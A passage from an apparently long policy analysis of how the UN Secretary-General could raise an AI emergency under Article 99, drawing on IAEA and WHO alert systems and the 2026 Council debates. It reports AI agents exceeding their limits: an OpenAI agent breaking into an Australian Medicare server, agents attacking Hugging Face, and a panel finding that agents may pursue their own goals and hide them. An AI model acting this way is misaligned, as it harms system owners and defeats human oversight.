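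The Secretary-General could use the same arrangement if someone released a pathogen designed with the help of AI, though the inspectors would look for the pathogen, not the software. No equivalent exists for an AI system that has escaped its operators. Investigators would need the system, its logs and engineers who could explain them, and the Secretary-General has no right to any of these.

### Attempts to build an early-warning office

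Pérez de Cuéllar told the Council in 1985 that crises had often reached it too late to be prevented. According to Security Council Report, he suggested that the Council set up a procedure to "keep the world under continuing survey". Two years later he created an Office for Research and the Collection of Information in the Secretariat. Its small staff followed the news, gathered material on possible conflicts and had the job of alerting him early.

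Boutros-Ghali closed the office in 1992, when he merged several political offices into one department. In January of that year, the first Council meeting of heads of state and government had asked him how the UN could get better at identifying potential crises. He replied in June, a few months after closing the unit that collected information, with *An Agenda for Peace*. The report asked governments for more information and called for more fact-finding so that he could meet his responsibilities under Article 99.

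After the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 and the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, critics blamed the UN's failures partly on its lack of early warning, risk analysis and intelligence, according to Security Council Report. This explanation is incomplete for Rwanda. Three months before the genocide, the commander of the UN force there, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York that an informant had described arms caches and preparations to kill Tutsis. Officials at headquarters refused him permission to seize the weapons and did not take the warning to the Council. A better analysis office would have helped only if officials had been willing to act on its work.

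In 2000 a panel on peace operations led by Lakhdar Brahimi proposed an analysis unit. It would have pooled staff from across the Secretariat to keep databases, study trends and warn senior officials of approaching crises. Many developing countries suspected that it would become an intelligence service and give powerful states a pretext to interfere. Kofi Annan scaled the plan down, but member states still did not agree to it, and the UN never created the unit.

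A later attempt, Human Rights Up Front, began in 2013 after the review of the UN's conduct in Sri Lanka. It called for earlier and franker briefings to the Council, including formal ones under Article 99. Governments disliked being the subject of such briefings, and the effort did not last. In 2019 an independent review of the UN's work in Myanmar concluded that member states had not given the organisation the political support it needed.

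The Secretary-General now relies on several smaller arrangements. The UN's political department has officers who follow each region, peacekeeping missions have their own analysts, and an Operations and Crisis Centre, set up in New York in 2013, monitors events around the clock. They are organised by country because they look for wars, coups and massacres. None of them would be responsible for a failing AI system in a Texas data centre until it caused trouble somewhere they were watching.

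### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The facts of an AI incident can take a long time to reach even the government of the country concerned, as happened in Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its agents to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

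Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

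| Period in 2026 | What happened | Days | Who knew by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | The break-in went unnoticed until OpenAI's security team recorded it | Up to 54 | OpenAI |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI prepared and sent a notification | 29 | Nobody in government, because the email lay unread |
| 10 to 19 September | The agency found the email, confirmed the flaw and passed the news up | 9 | The Prime Minister's office |
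| 19 to 24 September | The government prepared to announce the breach | 5 | The public |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew of the access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI said it found the access during a wider review of its agents' activity, which it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face breach in July. Its staff were going back over billions of test and training runs. Without the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare access might have gone unnoticed. The Australian government's systems had not detected it either.

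OpenAI then took about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, and it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They spent the next few days confirming the flaw and told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while in New York for the General Assembly. He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

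Nothing in these accounts suggests that anybody informed the UN before Albanese spoke to reporters, and there was little reason to. The website held aggregate health care statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The case is a loss-of-control incident in the sense used here, because the agent went around access controls and nobody noticed in time to stop it, but it was far from an emergency.

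A worse incident would probably come to light faster. If an agent had shut down hospitals, doctors would have noticed within minutes, and the company would have had good reason to search its records at once. But the doctors would not have known the cause, just as Hugging Face saw that it was under attack but did not know whose agents were responsible. If a system spread quietly and did no visible harm at first, a Secretary-General could learn of it weeks after the best moment to act, as the Australian delays suggest.

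### The scientific panel and the technology office

The UN now has a body that can explain AI to a Secretary-General. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Guterres told reporters at a UN press conference that he had proposed its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The Assembly appointed them, and they serve in a personal capacity under co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

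The panel's regular work is slow by design. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and, according to the United Nations, will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Between annual reports it can issue shorter briefs on new problems. It published the first brief, about the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September.

In the United Nations announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that loss of control occurs when an AI system acts on its own and people can no longer be sure of steering, limiting or halting it. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal (one the system's makers did not intend), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three had come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity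 practices. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", which is the Council's job. A Secretary-General who wanted to argue under Article 99 that an AI failure could threaten peace could now cite an independent scientific body that the General Assembly set up.

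The Secretary-General would find it hard to cite the panel in the first days of an emergency, though. The brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and 26 days after OpenAI and METR had published their own investigations. The UN's summary gives the same figures as METR, and the panel contributed by placing the evidence in the context of wider research. The panel has no power to enter a company or demand its records, so it relies on goodwill. When Guterres welcomed the brief, he encouraged experts from AI companies and national safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

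The panel's remit also excludes military AI, so a false alarm in nuclear command would fall outside it. Guterres told an international meeting in July that military uses were his biggest concern about the technology (Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026)).

The fastest way for the Secretary-General to get help would be to ask panel members informally. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The office's head, Amandeep Gill, reports to the Secretary-General and could reach Bengio or another member by telephone within hours. The panel's findings do not need UN approval, so the Secretary-General could not order a quick opinion from the whole group, but individual members could say whether a company's account of an incident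 was plausible.

The technology office is a small policy team that has helped to organise the UN's talks on AI. It has no system for monitoring incidents. The panel's funding is uncertain too. The Assembly told Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources", and a journalist at his press conference pointed out that the UN expected to run out of cash that July. He replied that he was sure he would find funds.

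Countries vary widely in their ability to detect an incident. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from Gill in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A government without such a team might not know that its networks were part of an emergency, and so could not warn the Secretary-General.

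### Nobody has to tell the UN

No treaty or UN resolution appears to oblige companies or governments to report AI incidents to the UN. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Dario Amodei asked for international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents when he addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. His request suggests that such mechanisms did not yet exist.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. European Union law requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Neither law provides for sharing these reports with the UN. Both duties depend on what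 the company knows, so neither would have helped in the Australian case before August.

The public record is a poor way to learn of an AI emergency. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents, but it compiles the entries from press coverage, so anyone relying on it would learn of an emergency only after the press had reported it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is dated 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended, and its summary is AI-generated.

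Company heads can also go to the UN themselves. At the September meeting, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that AI had attacked his company and that the company had used AI to defend itself (Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026)). A chief executive could telephone the Secretary-General during an incident, but a company facing lawsuits or angry shareholders has good reasons to wait.

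Guterres tried to close the gap before leaving office. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called on governments to agree within a year on a common framework for AI risks, under which they would report serious incidents across borders. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the summit's declaration was a political appeal and that there was no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. In the September debate, the United States opposed a global regulatory body and China called for emergency response mechanisms. An incident-reporting duty would be a much smaller step than a regulator, but the American government might not see it that way. Its representative told the Council in 2025 that it "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to centralise control of AI (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

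### How nuclear inspectors and health officials raise the alarm

Two other international alarm systems show what a reporting duty can achieve and how slowly it can work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments agree in advance to declare their material and admit inspectors. Under Article XII of the agency's Statute, inspectors report any breach to the agency's head, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that a state has not complied, it must tell the Security Council.

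The system worked fairly quickly in North Korea. After the government declared its nuclear material in May 1992, inspectors took samples that suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two more sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the board reported the country to the Council on 1 April. The same procedure took three and a half years with Iran. An exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the board reported the matter to the Council only in February 2006, after long negotiations between Iran and European governments.

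The agency gives the Council technical findings from inspectors who have visited the site, which no Secretary-General could offer about AI. But it is not a model for alerting the Council quickly, because the inspectors' findings must first go through a board of governments.

Governments have also agreed on a faster warning system for nuclear accidents. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By the end of September governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could release dangerous radiation across a border. An AI reporting duty would need to do something similar. However, a government usually learns of an accident at a nuclear plant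 from the plant's operator or regulator, while the Australian case suggests that an AI company may not know about its own accidents.

Public health has the more useful model. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that "may constitute" an international emergency. Officials answer four questions: whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two positive answers trigger the duty to notify, even if the cause is unknown.

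The WHO does not have to wait for the government, either. It can act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. The head of the WHO decides whether to declare an emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. This role is similar to the Secretary-General's under Article 99, except in how they get their facts.

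Even this system can be late. A duty to report gets the facts to an official sooner, but the official can still hesitate to declare an emergency. WHO staff learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a local health authority's website. They asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the WHO declared an emergency only on 30 January. An independent review later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting.

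### The least evidence for a responsible letter

Waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of Article 99. In July, the scientific panel said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may lose the chance to act if they wait for it to become conclusive, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But after a false alarm, governments might cut network connections or accuse each other without cause, and the Council would listen less carefully the next time. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what the Secretary-General requests in the letter. Asking governments to share information requires less evidence than asking them to shut down a company's data centres.

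At a minimum, the Secretary-General should confirm with two independent sources that the event happened. These could be the developer and a victim, or the cybersecurity agencies of two countries. One source is not enough because almost everyone who could report the event has a stake in it. A government may want to embarrass a rival, and a company may play down its fault. Logs and recordings are also easy to forge, and AI makes forging them easier.

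The Secretary-General also needs some sign that the danger is continuing or could return. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, has proposed a scale of warning levels for loss of control that runs from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of the means of control. The group's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* separates patterns that would be worrying if observed from documented evidence that they are occurring. A letter should rest on documented evidence. The Secretary-General should expect that evidence to be patchy, because the group's 2025 exercises, built around a loss of control at a leading AI company, found that existing monitoring and response lag well behind what the systems can do.

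The letter would not have to establish who was responsible, why the system behaved as it did or how much harm it would eventually cause, but it should say which of these are unknown. The Secretary-General would still need to link the emergency to a threat to international peace. The evidence for that link usually comes from watching governments, which the UN's political staff know how to do.

By this standard, the proof in the Medicare case was good enough by 15 September, because OpenAI had admitted the break-in and Australian technicians had confirmed the flaw. A letter would still have been wrong, since the incident was over and had done little harm. In the first hours of a real emergency, the Secretary-General could face the threat of grave harm with only one frightened source.

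The Secretary-General could then borrow from the WHO's method without its legal powers. He or she could telephone the company and its home government, ask both to confirm or deny the report within a few hours, and tell them that a letter to the Council was under consideration. Hammarskjöld used the prospect of Article 99 in much the same way over Jordan. If two governments then confirmed that the same system was running on their networks and the developer admitted that it could not stop it, the letter should go out that day. If the company and its government both refused to answer, the Secretary-General could report the refusal to the Council, provided there was other evidence of the danger. An engineer's warning without documents or a second witness would justify the telephone calls but not the letter.

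## Other ways an AI emergency could reach the Security Council

Council members, other states and the General Assembly can each bring an AI emergency to the Council without the Secretary-General's help. The Council has discussed AI since 2023 without any Article 99 letter. Article 99 matters only when governments would not use these other routes.

### What governments can do themselves

Any Council member can demand a meeting under Rule 2 without producing evidence or claiming that the matter threatens peace. Rule 2 is therefore at least as quick as Article 99. The Council also sometimes discusses the conduct of its most powerful members. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the Council held an emergency meeting in January 2026 on an American military operation in Venezuela.

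A Council member that has only a rumour to report can raise it in closed consultations under "any other business", without putting it on a formal agenda. The UN publishes no record of what members say there. Members can also host an informal Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria, who started the practice in 1992. The hosts can invite anyone, including an engineer who has just left an AI company. The Council takes no decisions at these meetings, and members may stay away.

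States outside the Council can write to it under Article 35. The President's duty under Rule 3 covers their letters too, but Pakistan's experience in 2020 suggests that a state without a seat does better to find a member that will make the request. Australia could have tried this over the Medicare breach, although a breach that mild hardly called for an emergency meeting. The Prime Minister's office had known about the breach for about four days when the Council met in New York on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI. Albanese was in the city that day and told reporters about the breach as the Council met, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

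The General Assembly can refer a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 11 of the Charter, but this is slower because 193 states would normally have to agree on a text first.

The Assembly is more useful when a veto has blocked the Council. Under its 1950 resolution *Uniting for Peace*, it can meet in emergency special session within 24 hours when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace. Nine members of the Council or a majority of all UN members can call the session, and no state can veto it. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Two days later the Council called an emergency special session despite Russia's vote against it, and the Assembly met the next day.

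In an AI emergency, governments could use such a session to demand that a permanent member share information or shut a system down. The demand would only be a recommendation, like the one made over Gaza. The procedure also applies only after the Council has failed to act, and by then a system that spreads through computer networks would have had several days to do so.

### Five meetings on AI

The Council has held five high-profile meetings on AI, each organised by the member holding the presidency that month. Global Issues reported that the British meeting of July 2023 was the first on AI's potential threats to peace. None of the five appears to have produced a resolution or presidential statement.

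| Date | Convened by | Subject | What Guterres asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI | Council leadership on transparency and oversight; a new UN body on AI; a treaty by 2026 against weapons that work without human control |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI and the maintenance of peace | Quick creation of a scientific panel and a global dialogue; the same weapons ban |
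| 24 September 2025 | Republic of Korea | AI in international peace and security | Human control over every use of force; the same weapons ban; clear rules for military AI |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety of the most advanced AI, including loss of control | No speech by him reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change | Common standards for advanced AI; independent oversight; direct communication channels between countries; urgent talks on the weapons treaty |

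Guterres used these meetings to ask for institutions and treaties, and he got more from the Assembly than from the Council. In 2023 he welcomed calls for a UN body modelled on organisations such as the IAEA. In 2024 he told the Council that the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted that September, committed governments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*. The Assembly created both in 2025. He has made less progress on autonomous weapons. He first asked the Council's members for a treaty by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still calling for urgent negotiations, Yeni Şafak reported.

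The French meeting came closest to the subject of an AI emergency. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that the subject belonged to the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. An unnamed European diplomat told Reuters that loss of control fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reported that the diplomat worried most that algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war.

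Four outside experts briefed the members: Bengio, Amodei, Delangue and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Three of them asked for better incident reporting, which a Secretary-General would need before using Article 99. Amodei wanted international reporting of serious incidents, and Bengio wanted governments to agree on a definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting them. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share news of threats. Such a system might have exposed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents sooner, but Altman did not offer to report to the Council in the meantime.

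Delangue spoke to the Council 69 days after his company disclosed the attack. On 14 September, nine days before the meeting, France had confirmed that it planned to hold one on AI but had not yet fixed a date, according to Estado de Minas' *Conselho de Segurança da ONU terá reunião sobre inteligência artificial* (2026). WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) shows that Latvia's debate had a date and a theme by 11 November, almost two weeks before it took place. Meetings like these let experts address the Council and make diplomats familiar with the subject, but they would coincide with an emergency only by chance.

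The Council's members have also discussed AI less formally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and France, Greece and the Republic of Korea hosted one on trustworthy AI in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In early September 2026 the members held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

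The Council has found it harder to agree on a text than to agree to meet. It was due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, its first in five years, on 11 September 2026. The negotiations had reportedly been tense, partly because of new language on technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). A resolution on a failing AI system would probably be even harder to negotiate.

### What the permanent members said in 2026

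The United States objects to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council on 23 September that discussion there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He wanted countries to regulate AI separately and the Council to limit itself to sharing good practice. Nine days earlier, President Trump had called warnings that AI threatens humanity a hoax.

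Kratsios came to the meeting to speak, and he did not say that the Council should not discuss AI. An American government could consistently accept an urgent meeting about an incident and refuse any resolution that limited what American companies may build. The United States itself convened a meeting on AI in 2024, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, but that was under the previous president.

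China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, which dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took as a reference to the United States. He wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. China's stated position is friendlier to an Article 99 letter than the American one. However, Fu spoke in general terms and did not commit China to telling the Council about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. China might also support a letter about an American company mainly because it embarrassed a rival.

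The United Kingdom and France were the most open to international action. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for Xinhua's Chinese service, summarizes both speeches. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments must ensure that AI is safe and its makers are transparent, and must prepare better for AI accidents. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and asked states to write common rules within the UN. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Miliband said Britain would put AI at the center of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year. Britain may therefore prefer to pursue the subject there, where Russia and China also sit but nobody has a veto.

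Russia, the remaining permanent member, partly sided with the United States. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should involve governments and proceed by consensus.

Given these positions, the United States would be the permanent member most likely to veto a resolution on an AI emergency, especially if the emergency began at an American company. The veto does not apply to votes on the agenda, so the United States would have to persuade six other members to keep the subject off it, even though all five permanent members have already discussed AI in the Council. Opponents of Council involvement would have a stronger case arguing that the Council may discuss AI but should not regulate it. The Stimson Center describes states as divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

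### A subject without its own agenda item

AI does not appear to have its own item on the list of matters of which the Council is seized, which the Secretary-General regularly circulates. The Council took up AI each time under the heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", which it uses for themes not tied to a particular country. In September 2025, for instance, the President read out this heading and then the subject, "artificial intelligence in international peace and security", according to a United Nations (2025) transcript. The United Nations also listed the December 2024 meeting under the same heading.

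On 31 December 2025 four Council members, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia, issued a joint statement that committed them to "remain seized of the implications of AI". The statement bound only those four. The Council itself becomes seized of a matter when it adopts an agenda that contains it, and no group of members can do that by declaration.

A letter about an AI emergency would therefore concern a new matter even under the strict definition that Dorn describes, which excludes Tunisia and Gaza. A general debate about AI does not cover a particular system that is running out of control, just as a debate on terrorism does not cover a bombing the next day. A government might still object that the Council was already considering AI, but the objection would not matter much, since the Council met on Guterres's Gaza letter even though it had been discussing the war for two months.

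The President would still have to choose a heading for the meeting. A new item, named after the event or the letter, would let members return to the subject later and would stay on the list until the Council removed it, as happened with the Congo. Reluctant members might prefer the general heading, which would avoid an argument over whether AI deserves a permanent place on the agenda. A Secretary-General who mainly wanted a fast meeting could accept the general heading and ask for a separate item later.

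### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have started to set up their own channel for AI incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced the channel, along with regular talks, on 25 September 2026, the day after Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. The next exchange was due by November. Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement on incidents as narrow.

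The idea has a precedent in arms control. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised event that could set off a nuclear weapon. Each feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack, and an AI agent that broke into a foreign defence ministry could cause the same mistake. If the agent came from an American company, a private message from Washington could calm Beijing within hours, well before the Security Council had met. For a crisis between the American and Chinese governments, the channel is a better first resort than the Council.

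The channel has two weaknesses that a fast connection cannot fix. A government can pass on only what it knows, and in the Medicare case even the developer knew nothing for weeks. The channel also leaves out everyone else. Australia had no part in it, and neither country has announced any duty to inform the UN or the states harmed by an incident. Two governments that had agreed on a story might prefer that the Council never heard it. In November, Guterres nonetheless asked for more direct channels between countries to prevent misunderstandings and escalation.

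### The emergency platform that governments did not approve

Guterres had hoped for a more general tool. His 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* proposed an emergency platform for crises that cross both borders and fields of policy, such as a pandemic that also disrupts trade and schooling. According to a March 2023 policy brief, the Secretary-General would decide when to convene the platform, after consulting the presidents of the Assembly and, where appropriate, the Council. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and independent experts for a limited period. The brief's examples of a suitable crisis included large-scale disruption in cyberspace and the release of a biological agent.

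The platform could have suited an AI emergency better than Article 99 in one respect, because the Secretary-General could have convened the company that built the system together with the affected governments without first arguing that peace was at risk. But it could not have ordered anyone to do anything, and it would have relied on the companies' willingness to attend.

Governments did not approve the platform in the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024. The Pact promises a stronger response to "complex global shocks", recognises the Secretary-General's role in bringing states together in a crisis, and asks him to consider improvements within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. A Secretary-General may still invite anyone to an emergency call about AI, as any of his predecessors could. Nobody has to accept, whereas the President of the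 Council must call a meeting after an Article 99 letter.

### When no government will speak

Any one of the Council's fifteen members can get a meeting by asking for it. After an obvious disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack that cut off power to a country's hospitals, that country or a friendly government would probably ask within hours, and a letter from the Secretary-General would add only emphasis. Article 99 is needed when every government that knows about the danger would rather keep quiet.

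That is plausible for AI, because few governments would know at first, and those that did might have reasons to stay silent. The developer's home state might be protecting a company or a secret. A country whose networks the system had entered might not want to admit how easily it got in, or might depend on the developer's home state for defence and technology. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. A small state under attack might similarly need help from the country it would have to accuse. The United States and China might have learned of the danger through their channel and agreed to deal with it in private.

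The people who know most about an AI emergency might also have no government to raise it for them. Engineers and company executives cannot request a Council meeting as states can, and they may fear lawsuits, dismissal or a falling share price if they speak publicly. But they could talk to the Secretary-General in confidence, directly or through a member of the scientific panel, and the Secretary-General could write to the Council without naming them. If they told nobody, neither Article 99 nor Rule 2 would help.

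Even when a government is willing to raise the emergency, the Secretary-General might also be better placed to do it. If China asked for a meeting about an American system, or the United States about a Chinese one, the members would probably spend the first hours arguing about motives. The Council avoided that argument during the Congo crisis by discussing Hammarskjöld's letter instead of the Congolese accusation.

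The silence would rarely last, because a serious AI emergency would eventually do visible damage, but Article 99 could bring it to the Council sooner. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 43 days without announcing it, and towards the end the Australian government knew too. If the agent had still been spreading during those weeks, a Secretary-General who heard of it from an insider could have put it before the Council while there was still harm to prevent.

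## Who would hold the power: independence, selection and a possible vacancy in January 2027

Only the Secretary-General can invoke Article 99, so nobody can use it to warn the Council while the office is vacant. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. As of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, and the UN had announced no interim arrangement.

### How the permanent members choose

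Under Article 97, a candidate needs nine votes in the Council and no veto before the General Assembly can make the appointment, so the Secretary-General has to be someone all five permanent members can tolerate. According to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026), the Council has never sent the Assembly more than one name, and the Assembly has always accepted it.

Agreeing on a candidate sometimes takes many rounds of voting. In 1981 China kept vetoing a third term for Kurt Waldheim, and the United States kept vetoing his rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. After sixteen rounds the Council's President persuaded both men to step aside, and Javier Pérez de Cuéllar was chosen as the compromise. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. The Global Observatory's *Will It Be the Shortest Secretary-General Race in UN History* (2026)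 recounts that France then vetoed the English-speaking African candidates, and the United States and Britain vetoed the French-speaking ones, until France gave way and Kofi Annan won.

Since 1981 the Council has held informal straw polls before any formal vote. Members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion", and in later rounds the permanent members use red ballots to show whether a "discourage" vote might become a veto.

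### Independence from the governments that choose

Article 100 bars the Secretary-General from taking instructions from governments, but a candidate needs the consent of the Security Council's five permanent members to be appointed and reappointed. Ban Ki-moon told the Council in December 2025 that the prospect of a second five-year term leaves Secretaries-General "overly dependent" on the permanent members, and he recommended a single seven-year term. In 2025, states considered proposals on the length of the term, but the permanent members apparently accepted none.

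The record of Article 99 gives Ban's argument some support. All three express invocations (the Congo, Tunisia and Gaza) came in second terms. So did the letters on Tehran and Lebanon, which come closest to express invocations. Waldheim wrote an earlier, carefully vague letter on Lebanon in March 1976, about eight months before the Council recommended him for a second term. Guterres denied invoking the article over Myanmar in his first year. The cases are few, though, and Annan and Ban never cited the article to the Council in either of their two terms. Waldheim was still hoping for a third term when he wrote about Tehran.

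A Secretary-General who takes a side in a conflict risks a veto when seeking a second term. Trygve Lie backed the UN's military action in Korea in June 1950, and the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment that October.

A candidate may also take office already owing favours. *Backroom Deals*, a report by Donaldson and Carver for 1 for 8 Billion, which campaigns for a more open selection process, draws on more than 40 interviews with former diplomats, candidates and senior officials. It contains allegations that all five permanent members have compromised candidates' independence over the years, including Guterres's. The allegations come from an advocacy group, and private bargains are hard to verify. Security Council Report makes a related point more cautiously, saying it will matter whether the next Secretary-General can choose senior staff free of electoral promises.

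Four of the six people running by June had publicly committed to principles of independence, according to Envoy's *Murky Backroom Deals Keep Secretary-General Selection Process in the Shadows* and the list of candidates at the time. The exceptions were Macky Sall and Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, although Grossi called the principles "common sense".

### What governments want from the next Secretary-General

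At a Security Council debate on the UN's leadership in December 2025, many speakers favoured assertive use of Article 99. Denmark, Pakistan, the Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone and Somalia were among those that treated it as a key tool of leadership. Guyana said it mattered more whether states would support a Secretary-General who acted.

Two permanent members, the United States and Russia, described a smaller job. The United States spoke of a "chief administrative officer" who would respect state sovereignty, and Russia referred to "the future head of the Secretariat". Both phrases come close to the Charter's language in Article 97 but leave out the power in Article 99. Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the United States has traditionally hoped for a Secretary-General whose policies align with its own.

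The candidates therefore faced two audiences when they appeared before the General Assembly. Michelle Bachelet and Grossi took questions on 21 April, and Rebeca Grynspan and Sall on 22 April, for three hours each (IISD's *UN Secretary General Candidates to Face Member States*). Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, followed on 18 June. All six candidates faced a question about Article 99, but nobody could enforce a promise made in reply. A firm yes would have pleased most of the Assembly but might have worried a government with a veto.

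Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates entered the race after those dialogues. She was more closely involved with an Article 99 letter than most of her rivals, because she was her country's UN ambassador in December 2023, when it drafted the resolution responding to Guterres's letter on Gaza. She has promised to make ending the war in Sudan a priority in her first hundred days. Critics accuse the Emirates of arming one side in that war, which the Emirates deny, so her independence from her own government would come under scrutiny too.

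### Ten polls without a winner

The Council held its tenth straw poll on 30 November. The figures below are leaked results for the leading four of the eight candidates, as reported in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) and an Associated Press story in Arab News.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | "Discourage" votes from permanent members |
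|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
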